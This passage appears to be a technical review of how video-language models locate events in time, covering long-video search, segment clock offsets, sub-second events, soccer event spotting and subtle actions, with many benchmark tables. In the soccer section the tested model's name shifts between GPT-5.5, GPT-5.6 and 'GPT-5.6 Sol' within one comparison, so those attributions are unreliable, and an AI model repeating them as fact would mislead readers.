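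Seo and Kim describe the open models as collapsing by a factor of 5 to 120, but the largest factors are misleading. Answering every query with the whole video would score roughly 26% on Charades-STA, where an event fills about a quarter of the clip, and roughly 0.2% on ExtremeWhenBench. That is a 130-fold drop with no loss of skill. InternVL3.5-8B scored only ten points above this baseline on Charades-STA, so its 120-fold drop mostly reflects the lower baseline on ExtremeWhenBench. The drops for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemini 3.5 Flash are more informative because both scored well above the baseline on Charades-STA.

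The Charades-STA column probably understates how far commercial models' scores fall, because it seems to use the original, faulty reference segments. In the *TimeLens* tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 17 points higher against the corrected segments than against the originals.

GPT-5.4's score of 1.3% mainly reflects how few frames it was given. With 64 frames, a video of average length has a gap of 71 seconds between frames, so a nine-second event appears in a frame about one time in eight. With 512 frames the score rose to 4.2%, although 50.7% of the answers were unreadable and counted as zero. The readable answers averaged about 8.5%.

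Having too few frames can't explain Qwen3.5-9B's score in the same way. Its mIoU rose steadily from 2.2% with 128 frames to 11.0% with 2,048, and might have kept rising with more. But with 2,048 frames, the model gets one frame every 2.2 seconds in an average video, so about four frames show a nine-second event. If the model always found the event, that spacing would allow an mIoU of around 75%.

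The benchmark's design helped CLIP somewhat. Each event began as a set of descriptions of single frames, and many of the questions read like picture captions, such as one asking when a framed black-and-white photo of a smiling couple appears. GPT-5.4's scoring was meant to remove questions answerable from one still frame, but some evidently got through. The final check also helped CLIP slightly by removing questions on which it had done badly. If all 102 removed questions had stayed in and CLIP had scored zero on each, its mIoU would have been 25.7% instead of 26.9%.

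### Shortening the search

Seo and Kim then gave the models only a window of video around each event and varied how much surrounding footage it included. Qwen3.5-9B received up to 768 frames per window.

| Clip length | Qwen3.5-9B, mIoU |
|---|---|
| 30 s | 57.2% |
| 1 min | 54.1% |
| 5 min | 46.6% |
| 10 min | 38.1% |
| 20 min | 26.5% |
| 40 min | 9.8% |
| Full video (76 min on average) | 5.3% |

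With 30 seconds of video, Qwen3.5-9B did as well as it did on Charades-STA. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 57.8%, well above its 46.6% on Charades-STA, perhaps because the crops were provided at five frames per second. CLIP overtook Qwen3.5-9B once the clip was somewhere between 10 and 20 minutes long, but it overtook Gemini 3.5 Flash only on the full videos. The results on short clips are the best evidence that the models can recognise these events and roughly locate their start and end when there is little video to search.

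In this experiment, longer videos also have sparser frames. With a fixed budget of 768 frames, the gap between frames grows from a fraction of a second in the short clips to 5.9 seconds in the full videos, which by itself makes locating a nine-second event much less precise. But at ten minutes the gap is still under a second and the score has already fallen by 19 points, so sparse frames can't be the main cause of the early decline.

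The event was also in the middle of every clip. A model that always answered with the middle nine seconds would probably score above 60% at any length without looking at the video. Qwen3.5-9B wasn't doing this on long clips, since its score dropped. On a 30-second clip, a vague preference for the middle would help, so 57.2% may overstate how well it places boundaries.

### Why stretched and spliced videos mislead

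An easier way to get long test videos is to pad short ones with unrelated footage. Seo and Kim did this with Charades-STA. Qwen3.5-9B scored 57.2% on the original clips, 24.7% when they were padded to ten minutes, and 18.3% at twenty minutes. It scored 37 to 38% on natural videos cropped to ten minutes.

Padding the videos made the task harder by making some queries ambiguous. Charades-STA queries are broad, and "a person walks through the doorway" may describe something in the padding just as well as the intended event. Among the 200 worst failures at each length, the model's answer lay inside the padding in 47% of cases at ten minutes and 74.5% at twenty. Many of those answers may have matched the query but been counted as wrong.

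Splicing can also make a test too easy. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) tests whether Qwen3-VL-235B can find a single conspicuous frame inserted into a long video and answer a question about it. The model succeeded every time on videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% of the time at about two hours. An event in a natural video is harder to find than an inserted frame because the surrounding footage shows the same people in the same rooms. The result shows that the model can use a frame from anywhere in a two-hour input, which is necessary for search but much easier than telling one handshake from another.

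Hugging Face's *TimeScope* (2025) splices moving clips of five to ten seconds, rather than still frames, into videos of up to eight hours. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro kept strong accuracy beyond one hour. Models are asked what the clip shows, so they can pass without saying when it appears. *NeMo* (2025), a similar test, notes that software could cut the long input into pieces and check each one separately. It rules out this shortcut because it is meant to measure memory over a long input, but someone who only wants to find an event has no reason to avoid it.

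### Counting the failures

Seo and Kim examined the errors in Qwen3.5-9B's best run, which used 2,048 frames. In that run, 1,817 answers, 80% of the total, had an IoU below 0.05. They drew 100 of these at random and had GPT-5.4 sort them into categories. It classed 85 as search errors, 11 as boundary errors, and none as refusals or unreadable answers. Search errors were distinguished from boundary errors by a threshold of five minutes between the answer and the event.

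The five-minute cut-off is more questionable than the use of an AI classifier, since a script could also check how many minutes an answer is from the event. An answer four minutes away from a nine-second event counts as a boundary error, though a viewer who jumped there would see nothing relevant. A random guess in a 76-minute video also lands within five minutes of the event about 13% of the time. The 11 "boundary errors" are therefore no more than random guessing would produce, and with a stricter cut-off, even more of the failures would count as search failures. Seo and Kim didn't test other cut-offs.

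The 85% figure also leaves out the 456 answers that at least partly overlapped the event. These must account for nearly all of the model's 11.0% mIoU, and if the other 1,817 contributed nothing, the 456 have an average IoU of about 0.55, close to the model's level on Charades-STA. So in the fifth of cases where Qwen3.5-9B's answer overlapped the event, it placed the boundaries about as well as it does in a short clip. Those events may be easier than the rest, but the result is consistent with the cropping experiment.

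The count doesn't show why an answer was wrong. The model may have missed the event, chosen a similar moment, or found the right event but written down the wrong time. The benchmark's code repository, NAVER AI's *ExtremeWhenBench*, gives a reason to take the last possibility seriously. Reruns of the 768-frame test scored 4.7% and 4.9%, near the published 5.3%, but only when the evaluation software passed on the video file itself. When the software extracted the frames first, the information about when each frame occurred was lost and the score fell about tenfold. Those extra failures would look like search errors, even though the model received the same frames.

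### Retrieving first, then grounding

Seo and Kim's pipeline combines CLIP's ability to find the right region of a video with a language model's ability to handle short clips. CLIP compares the question with one frame per second and picks the three moments that match best, at least a minute apart. The pipeline cuts out a minute on each side of each moment, about six minutes of video in total. Qwen3.5-9B then searches only those six minutes for the event.

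This method reached an mIoU of 35.4%, compared with 26.9% for CLIP alone. Seo and Kim report a 6.7-fold gain over the language model alone, based on the 5.3% that Qwen3.5-9B scored, also with 768 frames. The gain is 3.2-fold over the model's best score, 11.0% with 2,048 frames. Some of the gain comes from denser sampling, since 768 frames over six minutes is about two per second instead of one every six seconds.

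Retrieving more windows makes it more likely that they include the event, but leaves the model more video to search. One five-minute window around CLIP's top pick contained the event 81.6% of the time, and the pipeline scored 30.2%. Ten windows, about 20 minutes of video, almost always contained it, but the pipeline scored only 29.5%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 46.6% when given a five-minute clip that always contained the event, so perfect retrieval might add another ten points. Seo and Kim tested only one retriever.

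Searching a text collection and then reading the best passages has long been standard in question answering, and video researchers have built similar systems. The survey *Watch, Remember, Reason* (2026) lists UniTime as a long-video method because UniTime locates a coarse region before refining the times. Some Gemini Flash models have a mode that works on a similar principle, in which they request the stretches of video they need, but ExtremeWhenBench predates this mode and has no score for it. Training can also improve search without a separate retriever. Zhu and colleagues' trained model scored 27.8 points of mIoU above its base model on one long-video benchmark, more than twice its average gain.

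*MomentSeeker* (Yuan, Ni et al., 2025) measures the search step by itself. It cuts each video into clips, one of which exactly matches the event that people marked, and records how often a retrieval model ranks that clip first. The model can't make boundary errors because that clip already starts and ends in the right place.

Retrieval works when a few seconds of video are enough to identify the event. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that many questions about long videos require more. Its videos average 109 minutes, and a person has to watch an average of 16 minutes without a break to answer one of its visual questions. In its tests, a retrieval-based system missed small visual details and broke up chains of events by looking at isolated frames. On four-option temporal grounding questions, people scored 96.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.2% and GPT-5.2 44.6%, where random guessing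 would give 25%. The models had 128 frames, one every 51 seconds, so the gap to human performance reflects sparse input as well as weak reasoning. Still, a question such as when a character returns to a place he left earlier also requires the earlier scene, which a retriever that matches single frames isn't designed to fetch.

### When the clock restarts at zero

Cutting a long video into segments adds a source of timing errors. If a model receives the segment from 500 to 680 seconds and the event happens 50 seconds into it, the correct answer is 550 seconds, but a model that treats the segment as a complete video will answer 50.

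*SONIC-O1* (Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models count time from the start of a segment instead of the start of the full video. The benchmark has about 60 hours of conversations with sound, such as job interviews and court hearings. For 3,392 questions, a model receives a segment of up to three minutes and must identify when something happens relative to another event. The prompt gives the segment's start and end times in the full video and requires an answer on that scale. In the table, "clock restarted" is the share of answers that the researchers classed as counting from the start of the segment.

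| Model | Mean error | R1@0.5 | Clock restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12.0 s | 25.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60.0 s | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| VITA 1.5 | 116.1 s | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 158.6 s | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 234.5 s | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| OLA | 270.8 s | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 367.1 s | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| UniMoE-2.0 | 685.8 s | 1.0% | 39.4% |

Two random points in a three-minute segment are 60 seconds apart on average, so Qwen3-Omni was about as far off as a random guess. An answer inside the segment can't be off by more than 180 seconds, so the averages for the last four models come largely from answers outside it. One cause is counting time from the start of the segment instead of the start of the recording. If the segment starts 20 minutes into a recording, that mistake alone adds 1,200 seconds to the error.

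However, correcting the clock barely improves the scores. Radwan and colleagues wrote a script that adds the segment's start time to an answer when doing so brings it within ten seconds of the true start. The script corrected 7.6% of UniMoE-2.0's answers, far fewer than the 39.4% in the table, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The model's R1@0.5 rose by 1.14 points, to about 2%. No other model gained more than 0.2 points. The restarted clock greatly inflates the error in seconds, but the open models mostly hadn't found the event even within three minutes of video.

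A pipeline that cuts up videos can easily avoid this mistake. SONIC-O1's human annotators timed events from the start of each segment because it was easier, and software then added the offset. A model could also time events this way and leave the offset to software.

Even Gemini 3.0 Pro, which almost never restarted the clock, did worse on segments from longer recordings. Its R1@0.5 was 50.6% for videos under five minutes, 26.0% for those of 5 to 20 minutes and 18.6% for those of 20 to 60 minutes, although it never had to search more than three minutes at a time. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same videos stayed near 80% at all three lengths. Longer recordings may contain conversations that are harder to time, or Gemini may handle a time such as 2,437 seconds less reliably than one such as 37 seconds. Radwan and colleagues didn't test the same segment with different start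 times, which would show which explanation is right.

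## Events that last a second or less

Searching a long video can at best find a short clip that contains the event. The model must then detect the event, which may be visible for only a few frames, as when a hand sets down a glass or a racket meets a ball. The cleanest test of this ability is to give the model every frame of a very short clip, so that there is nothing to search and the event can't fall between sampled frames.

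### The frame where a hand lets go

Harari, Sidorov and colleagues (2025), in *Action Without Interaction*, ran this test on phone videos of people handling everyday objects. They recruited 250 online workers to mark more than 20,000 moments when an object touches or separates from a hand, a surface or another object. For the experiment, they cut three clips from each of 33 videos. Each of the 99 clips shows exactly one touch or release in ten frames, or about 0.8 seconds at 12 frames per second. The models received the frames as numbered images and had to name the one in which the interaction began or ended.

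Without examples to learn from, most of the five models picked the exact frame about 10% of the time, no better than choosing one of the ten frames at random. Gemini 3 Pro came within one frame of the right answer 42.9% of the time, the highest score.

That tolerance also makes guessing easier. An event in any of frames 2 to 9 has three acceptable answers, and an event in frame 1 or 10 has two. If events were equally likely in every frame, a random pick would succeed (8 × 3 + 2 × 2) / 100 = 28% of the time, and a score of 42.9% would suggest modest skill.

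The events are mostly near the middle of the clips, according to the clip list in the supplement, although Harari and colleagues write that they spread them evenly over the ten frames. Two clips have unusable positions because the listed event comes before the clip starts. None of the other 97 has its event in the first or last frame, and 53 have it in frames 4 to 6. Someone who always answered "frame 5" without watching would therefore be within one frame on about 54% of the clips. No model scored that high without examples.

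| Answer | Exact frame | Within one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick, events spread evenly | 10% | 28% |
| Always "frame 5" | 16% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no examples | 8.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 9.6% | 35.4% |
| Repeating the frame number of one worked example | about 14% | about 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one worked example | 19.9% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, one worked example | 18.2% | 43.0% |
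| Two people | 43.0% | 81.4% |

Showing the model another clip with its correct answer roughly doubled exact-frame accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2. A second example added almost nothing. Each example also reveals what a typical answer is, which may explain most of the gain. A model that ignored the test clip and repeated the example's frame number would do nearly as well as GPT-5.2 did.

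Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the one-frame scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1 to 3.5 points, regardless of the number of examples. Asking them to name the object first changed their scores by between +2 and −5 points. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so neither prompt had a measurable effect on these two models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best, at 55.6%, when given two examples with handwritten explanations of how to find the frame. This was the highest one-frame score of any model in the study, and about the same as always answering "frame 5". With three or more such examples, it scored between 38% and 48%.

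Given the full videos, the same models named the objects correctly in 70% to 97% of cases. When allowed five guesses from a list of 15 actions, they included the right one 82% to 97% of the time. They could recognize that a hand was putting a candle on a table, but could not identify the frame in which the hand released it. Many wrong answers were frames with a visible gap between hand and object, either before the touch or after the release.

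People also had trouble finding the exact frame, so the one-frame score is the fairer comparison. They scored 81.4%, far above the fixed guess, which shows that the pictures contain the evidence. Only two people took the test, but their answers agreed closely.

Harari and colleagues also cut a control clip from each video, with hands and objects moving but no touch or release. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and both Gemini models named a frame every time and explained their choice. Qwen correctly answered that there was no event in 6 of 33 clips (18.2%), and the two people did so about 70% of the time. The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the models' errors. In the main-task prompt printed in the paper, the models are told that the sequence shows an interaction and asked for a frame number, with no option to answer "none". If the control clips used the same wording, a model could answer correctly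 only by contradicting its instructions. Even so, the models confidently explained events that never happened, so a model's explanation is poor evidence that it saw the event it describes.

### Questions that turn on half a second

In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test models on much more varied footage than ten frames of a hand, including sport, video games, wildlife, factory work, lightning and screen recordings. They wrote 1,000 questions, one per video, whose answers depend on brief events. A question might ask how many times a volleyball player hits the ball or which button a user clicks. For 300 of the questions, they timed every event that a viewer needs to see. These 609 events have a median length of 0.54 seconds, and 87.7% last a second or less. The videos are also short, with a median length of eight seconds, so most of them give a model little footage to search.

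The best of 34 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, at one frame per second, each answered 26.9% correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 20.4%. Most open models scored below 25%. People who watched the videos answered 84.3% of a 200-question sample correctly. The researchers excluded five of the 20 participants from that figure for poor-quality responses. A multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks the same option however the options are ordered.

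Seed-2.0-Pro's lead depends heavily on how ByteDance's software processes a video, and the company's interface doesn't show how it does this. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave the model at most 64 frames, sampled at one per second, its score fell to 24.0%, behind the smaller Seed-2.0-Lite at 33.1%.

All of these scores measure answers rather than timestamps, and a right answer doesn't prove that the model saw the event. Six models given only the text of the questions got 3.4% to 14.6% right. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting the frames that show the decisive events. Accuracy fell from 30.7% to 15.7% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 25.3% to 14.7% for Gemma-4-31B and from 20.7% to 13.0% for InternVL3.5-30B. These models kept at least half of their accuracy without seeing the event, presumably by using the scene before and after it.

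Wrong answers are also ambiguous because almost half of the questions ask for a count. A model that notices only three of a player's four hits gets no credit, though it might have timed those three well. The 135 questions about whether something happened, or what suddenly changed, are closer to grounding, because a model can hardly time an event it hasn't noticed. On these, Seed-2.0-Pro scored 50.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 41.5% and GPT-5.4 21.5%, compared with 81.1% for people.

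Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran one small grounding test. Three open models received up to eight frames per second and, for each of the 300 timed questions, had to give the start and end of every event that supports the answer. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Gemma-4-31B had the best F1 (14.6%), followed by Qwen3.6-27B (11.0%) and InternVL3.5-30B (3.7%). About 97% of the events contained at least one input frame, so the models almost always had some view of them.

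Much of that failure could still come from imprecise timing rather than from missing the event. At this threshold, an answer for a 0.54-second event can be off by at most 0.18 seconds, so a model that answers in whole seconds has almost no chance of passing. The paper doesn't report results with a tolerance of half a second or a second, which would have separated the models that detected the event from those that missed it.

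### What denser sampling adds

At one frame per second, a half-second event appears in a sampled frame only about half the time. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore reran four models at higher frame rates.

| Model | 1 frame/s | 5 frames/s | 8 frames/s | 16 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
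| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |

Both Gemini models gained about ten points between one and five frames per second and did not improve at higher rates. This roughly fits the length of the events. Five frames per second already puts two or three frames inside a half-second event, and a model that can't use three frames of a ball strike probably won't benefit from eight. The Qwen models barely gained at all. They received at most 128 frames (64 at the lowest rate), so their actual frame rate on longer videos was lower than the rate listed in the table, but half of the videos last eight seconds or less.

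GPT-5.4 improved from 20.4% to 29.8% when the sampling rate rose from one to eight frames per second, though it never received more than 50 frames. On 299 videos short enough to be unaffected by that limit, it improved from 17.1% to 31.8%. Testing GPT or Gemini on brief events at the usual one frame per second therefore underestimates them by about ten points.

Choosing frames by their relevance to the question didn't help. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tried two methods that use CLIP to select 64 frames this way. Evenly spaced frames captured 582 of the 609 events, while the two methods captured 567 and about 560, and accuracy changed by a point or less. The methods may not have helped because a frame from the middle of a quick action often doesn't look like the action's description.

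### Spotting events in sport

Sport has the longest history of work on timing brief events. In the task called event spotting, a system lists the events in a video and gives a single time for each, with no start or end, so scoring allows a tolerance around the correct time.

*Zero-Shot Multimodal Event Spotting in Soccer Broadcasts* (Kamal, Hasan and Braskich, October 2026) tested how well general models spot soccer events without any soccer training. It used three full matches containing 130 events: goals, shots, misses, corners, kick-offs and yellow cards. The software cut each match into overlapping 15-second clips and tiled 15 frames from each clip, one per second, into a single image. The model received this image with a transcript of the commentary and reported any event and its time. A further step merged duplicate reports of the same event.

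GPT-5.5 found 82.6% of the events, and 63.9% of its reports were correct, which gives an F1 of 72.0%. A report counted as correct if it named the right kind of event and fell within the annotated interval or no more than five seconds outside it. On the same matches, two older systems trained on soccer broadcasts, NetVLAD++ and CALF, reached F1 scores of 38.5% and 19.6%.

That comparison favours the general model in several ways. The trained systems had learned from another collection of broadcasts, with its own labelling conventions, and Kamal and colleagues didn't retrain them. They also had no transcript, which helped GPT-5.6 in a test on one match, where it reached an F1 of 50.0% from the commentary alone, 63.6% from the frames alone and 72.3% from both. F1 also depends on how many events a system reports. NetVLAD++ reported 103 per match and CALF 147, but the matches have about 43 events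 each, so a stricter cut-off would probably have raised their scores. By mean average precision (mAP), which scores a system's ranked list of reports without a cut-off, GPT-5.5 led NetVLAD++ by 76.2% to 56.8%. However, NetVLAD++ found 21 of the 22 corners, against 16 for GPT-5.5.

The general models' errors were mostly in identifying what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol often confused shots with misses, which differ only in where the ball ends up, and in one case a model mistook a replayed goal for a new one.

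GPT-5.5's reported timing error of 0.27 seconds isn't comparable with the frame errors in the contact-release study. Kamal and colleagues measured it only on reports that had already passed the five-second test, and they counted the error as zero anywhere inside the annotated interval. The model saw one frame per second, so it couldn't have placed a kick more precisely than that by sight. The result shows that GPT models, with help from a commentator, can find brief events in a two-hour broadcast to within a few seconds, which is precise enough for making a highlights reel.

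Systems built for precise spotting work at a much finer scale. *AdaSpot* (Xarles, Escalera and colleagues, 2026) describes one that classifies every frame as a particular event or as background. It processes all the frames at low resolution and identifies the region of each frame that matters most, typically the ball or the athlete. It then reprocesses only that region at high resolution, combines the two views, and passes the sequence through a component that tracks change over time. The larger version has fewer than 11 million parameters, while the open language models have billions. The table gives its mAP at three tolerances.

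| Footage | Exact frame | Within one frame | Within two frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 74.0% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| F3Set (finer distinctions between ball events) | 55.4% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Diving | 27.1% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Gymnastics | 18.2% | 54.7% | 65.2% |

Even a trained specialist model often misses the exact frame in diving and gymnastics, probably because the start of a somersault is less sharply defined than the moment a ball leaves a racket. In the work discussed here, nobody has run GPT or Gemini on these datasets at these tolerances, and mAP is a different measure from the accuracy that Harari and colleagues report. Still, a specialist model lands within one frame of nearly every tennis event, while general models do no better than a fixed guess on a ten-frame clip, so the specialist is almost certainly the better choice when a tenth of a second matters.

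The specialist model has three advantages, though it is hard to say which matters most. It trains on labelled examples of the types of events it will be tested on, it processes every frame, and it keeps enough detail in each one. Detail matters because a ball touching the ground can disappear when the picture is shrunk. When Xarles and colleagues removed the high-resolution view, exact-frame mAP in tennis fell from 73.3% to 71.2%, and mAP for ball actions in soccer, with a tolerance of half a second, fell from 53.0% to 48.0%. General models often work from small pictures, such as the 384 × 216 pixel frames in the soccer test.

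### Accuracy by event length

The usual grounding datasets contain few events of a second or less, so the shortest group in published breakdowns by length is events under ten seconds. Scores in that group are very low. *Zero-shot Video Moment Retrieval With Off-the-Shelf Models* (2022) reports an average mAP of 7.1 on these events for a method that splits videos at camera cuts and matches the pieces to the query with CLIP, compared with 26.2 for events of 10 to 30 seconds and 27.5 for longer ones. The trained systems of the time did better than this method on long events and even worse on short ones.

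More recent trained systems show the same pattern. Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) report in *MomentMix Augmentation with Length-Aware DETR for Temporally Robust Moment Retrieval* that UVCOM, a specialist model, scored an mAP on QVHighlights of 44.9 for events of 10 to 30 seconds and 10.7 for shorter ones. Some of that gap comes from IoU's penalty on short events. They therefore also checked how often the centre of a prediction from another model, QD-DETR, lay inside the event. It did so 37% of the time for events under 10 seconds, 74% for those of 10 to 30 seconds and 82% for longer ones.

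QD-DETR found short events in QVHighlights reasonably well for their size. Its results on short events have been read as poor localisation, but these events are also smaller targets. The videos last 150 seconds, so a random point lands inside an event of under 10 seconds less than 7% of the time, and inside one of over 30 seconds more than 20% of the time. QD-DETR was at least five times better than chance on the short events and at most about four times better on the long ones.

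Some of the remaining weakness comes from training, because few of the training videos contain short events. Park and colleagues created more short events by cutting long ones into pieces and placing the pieces among footage from other videos. They also reserved separate groups of the model's predictions for short, medium and long events. Together these changes raised the overall mAP on QVHighlights from 39.8 to 46.6.

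*Temporal Grounding of Video Large Language Model via Holistic Event Perception* (2026) reports that E.T.Chat, a video language model that finds times by matching individual frames, got worse as events got longer. The paper attributes this to the model's reliance on what the boundary frames look like. Moving an event's last frame to a later point in the video strongly affected E.T.Chat's answer, even though the frame was no longer part of the event. A model of this kind could do well on short events, which have only one or two frames, and do poorly on long ones.

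### Missing frames or failed perception

The best evidence on how much each cause contributes to the errors comes from an audit by Liu, Zhu and colleagues. Two reviewers judged whether the exact frames each model had received for the 300 timed questions were enough to answer them. The frames had to show every needed event clearly, with all its repetitions and any change of state the question asks about. This is stricter than requiring one frame inside the event.

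| Model | Enough evidence, 1 frame/s | Correct, 1 frame/s | Enough evidence, 8 frames/s | Correct, 8 frames/s | Correct where evidence was enough, 8 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 of 300 | 22.3% | 253 of 300 | 32.7% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69 of 300 | 24.7% | 291 of 300 | 30.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69 of 300 | 26.0% | 291 of 300 | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69 of 300 | 20.3% | 278 of 300 | 25.3% | 25.5% |
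| InternVL3.5-30B | 69 of 300 | 22.0% | 278 of 300 | 20.7% | 21.2% |

When models answered wrongly because or while the frames lacked enough evidence, supplying that evidence fixed few of the answers. At one frame per second, the frames were sufficient for fewer than a quarter of the questions, and about four in five wrong answers were to questions without enough evidence. At eight frames per second, reviewers found the frames sufficient for 81% of the questions GPT-5.4 got wrong and for 92% to 96% of those the open models got wrong.

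People scored 84.3%. GPT-5.4 started 62 points behind them on these questions and made up ten of those points with the extra frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro made up 11 of 57 points on the full set, and InternVL3.5-30B made up none. So on short videos, missing frames account for at most about a fifth of the gap to human accuracy, and most of the rest comes from the models failing to perceive or use what the frames show.

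The audit probably slightly understates the role of the input, because the reviewers knew the correct answers, and that makes it easier to spot a brief yellow flash in a row of stills. No one tested whether people could answer from the same frames without that help. A smaller check, which doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgement, used 43 questions whose videos were so short that the models received every frame. Gemma-4-31B answered 13 of these questions correctly, Qwen3.6-27B 9 and InternVL3.5-30B 5.

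Missing frames cause more of the errors as videos get longer. When a model is given 64 frames of a six-minute video, a half-second event appears in one of them only about one time in ten, so most answers will be wrong however good the model's perception is. Sampling a short window densely solves this problem, but the models tested so far would still get about two out of three such questions wrong.

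## Subtle behaviour and specialised footage

A model can time an event badly even when it has every frame it needs. Suppose a mouse washes its face with its front paws for eight seconds, then scratches the same spot with a hind paw for two. A model that classifies both behaviours as "mouse touching its face" will mark all ten seconds when asked to find the scratching, and get an IoU of 0.2. A higher frame rate wouldn't change that answer, because the model can't distinguish the two behaviours.

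### What makes an event subtle

Some events differ from the surrounding footage only by a small movement. *GMoT* (2026), a study of small spontaneous gestures, gives the example of a person with crossed arms who taps a finger. A model that relies on overall posture recognises the crossed arms but misses the tap.

Other events differ from a similar action only in direction, speed or force. Opening and closing a box, for example, differ only in direction. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of videos that differ in this way.

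Sometimes the action is easy to recognise, and the difficulty is telling which person or hand performs it. Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask in *FineBench* what "the second person from the left" is doing in a crowded film scene. Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) ask in *Sub-actions in Action* which hand holds the pan and which holds the lid.

Some distinctions also depend on a rule few viewers know. Researchers who study mice count touching the face with a forepaw as grooming and with a hind paw as scratching. AnyGroundBench, a benchmark covering five fields from Otsubo and colleagues, has queries for both. *VideoNet*, by Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, collects clips of 1,087 specialist actions, including "steppage gait", an abnormal walk that neurologists look for.

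Most of these tests do not require the model to give a time. The table also includes the timestamp task from *MTAVG-Bench 2.0* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which is about faults in AI-generated film scenes.

| Test | What the model has to tell apart | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| AnyGroundBench | Specialist events in five fields | Start and end time |
| MTAVG-Bench 2.0, timestamp task | Faults in acting, atmosphere and camera work | The fault and when it occurs |
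| TimeBlind | Direction, speed, force and order | Yes or no, or one of two options |
| FineBench | Who is doing what | One of four options |
| VideoNet | Specialist actions | Yes or no |
| Sub-actions in Action | The role of each hand | A written caption |

The tests without timestamps still matter for grounding. If a video shows a door opening at 10 seconds and closing at 40, a model that can't tell opening from closing has to guess between the two, and a wrong guess would look like a search error.

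### The same scene with different motion

Each of TimeBlind's 600 items consists of two videos that show the same people, objects and setting but differ in one aspect of the motion. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the right answer to each differs between the videos. A model that answers from the scenery gives the same answer for both videos and gets one of them wrong.

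The team used GPT-5 to draft descriptions of the pairs, then filmed more than half of the videos, took 24% from the internet and simulated the rest. Two reviewers had to approve every item. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which would happen one time in 16 by guessing.

| | Single questions | Whole items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 98.2% |
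| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 43.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 25.8% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

If Gemini 3 Pro distinguished some of the pairs and guessed on the rest, its score of 48.2% would mean that it distinguished about 45% of the pairs. Under the same assumption, Qwen3-VL-235B distinguished about 21%.

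The models were worse at judging how an action unfolds than at identifying the action. GPT-5 correctly answered 58.3% of the items about actions and changes of state, but 32.4% of those about properties such as speed and force. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.5% and 37.3% respectively. A query such as "the man begins to slow down" is therefore probably harder to ground than "the man opens the door", even when both events last several seconds.

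Most of the videos last less than 15 seconds, and the models received one frame per second, so a quick shake of a cup could fall partly between frames. But Li, Zhao and colleagues found that extra frames and reasoning helped little, with GPT-5 gaining only 3.3 points. This agrees with the results on half-second events, where most errors remained even when the models had enough frames.

### Keeping track of who acts

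FineBench has 199,420 questions about 64 15-minute film clips. Software built the questions from human labels of what each person in a frame is doing. It chose wrong options that resemble the right one, such as clapping or shaking hands when the person is waving. The commercial models answered questions about seven of the clips, while the open model in the table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered all of the questions.

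| Model | Person movement | Interaction between people | Object manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75.9% | 75.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9% | 68.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 73.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.7% | 63.8% | 73.9% |

Actions with objects are probably easier because the object helps identify the action. A phone in someone's hand rules out most of the other options, whereas listening to a person may look much like watching them. Faure and colleagues give no human score, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from ambiguous labels. The questions also contain clues to the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.5% without the video, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

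Its accuracy fell from 71.7% in scenes with two people to 53.4% in scenes with ten or more. Faure and colleagues attributed the drop to confusion about which person the question means, and tested this by adding a tool that gives the model that person's position in the picture. The tool raised Qwen2.5-VL's overall score by only 0.5 points and that of a weaker model, mPLUG-Owl3, by 2.8. Either the models make poor use of coordinates, or picking the wrong person isn't the main problem. People in crowds are also smaller and more often hidden, which coordinates can't fix.

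Models have more trouble with the roles of a person's two hands. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues had models caption first-person videos of everyday tasks, and GPT-5 mini checked the captions against the reference. On a sample of 200, its scores for the hands were within a point of a human's. Without extra training, Qwen3.5 described the right hand's role correctly in 32.2% of videos and the left hand's in 40.6%. The small model SmolVLM did so in 11.8% and 14.6%.

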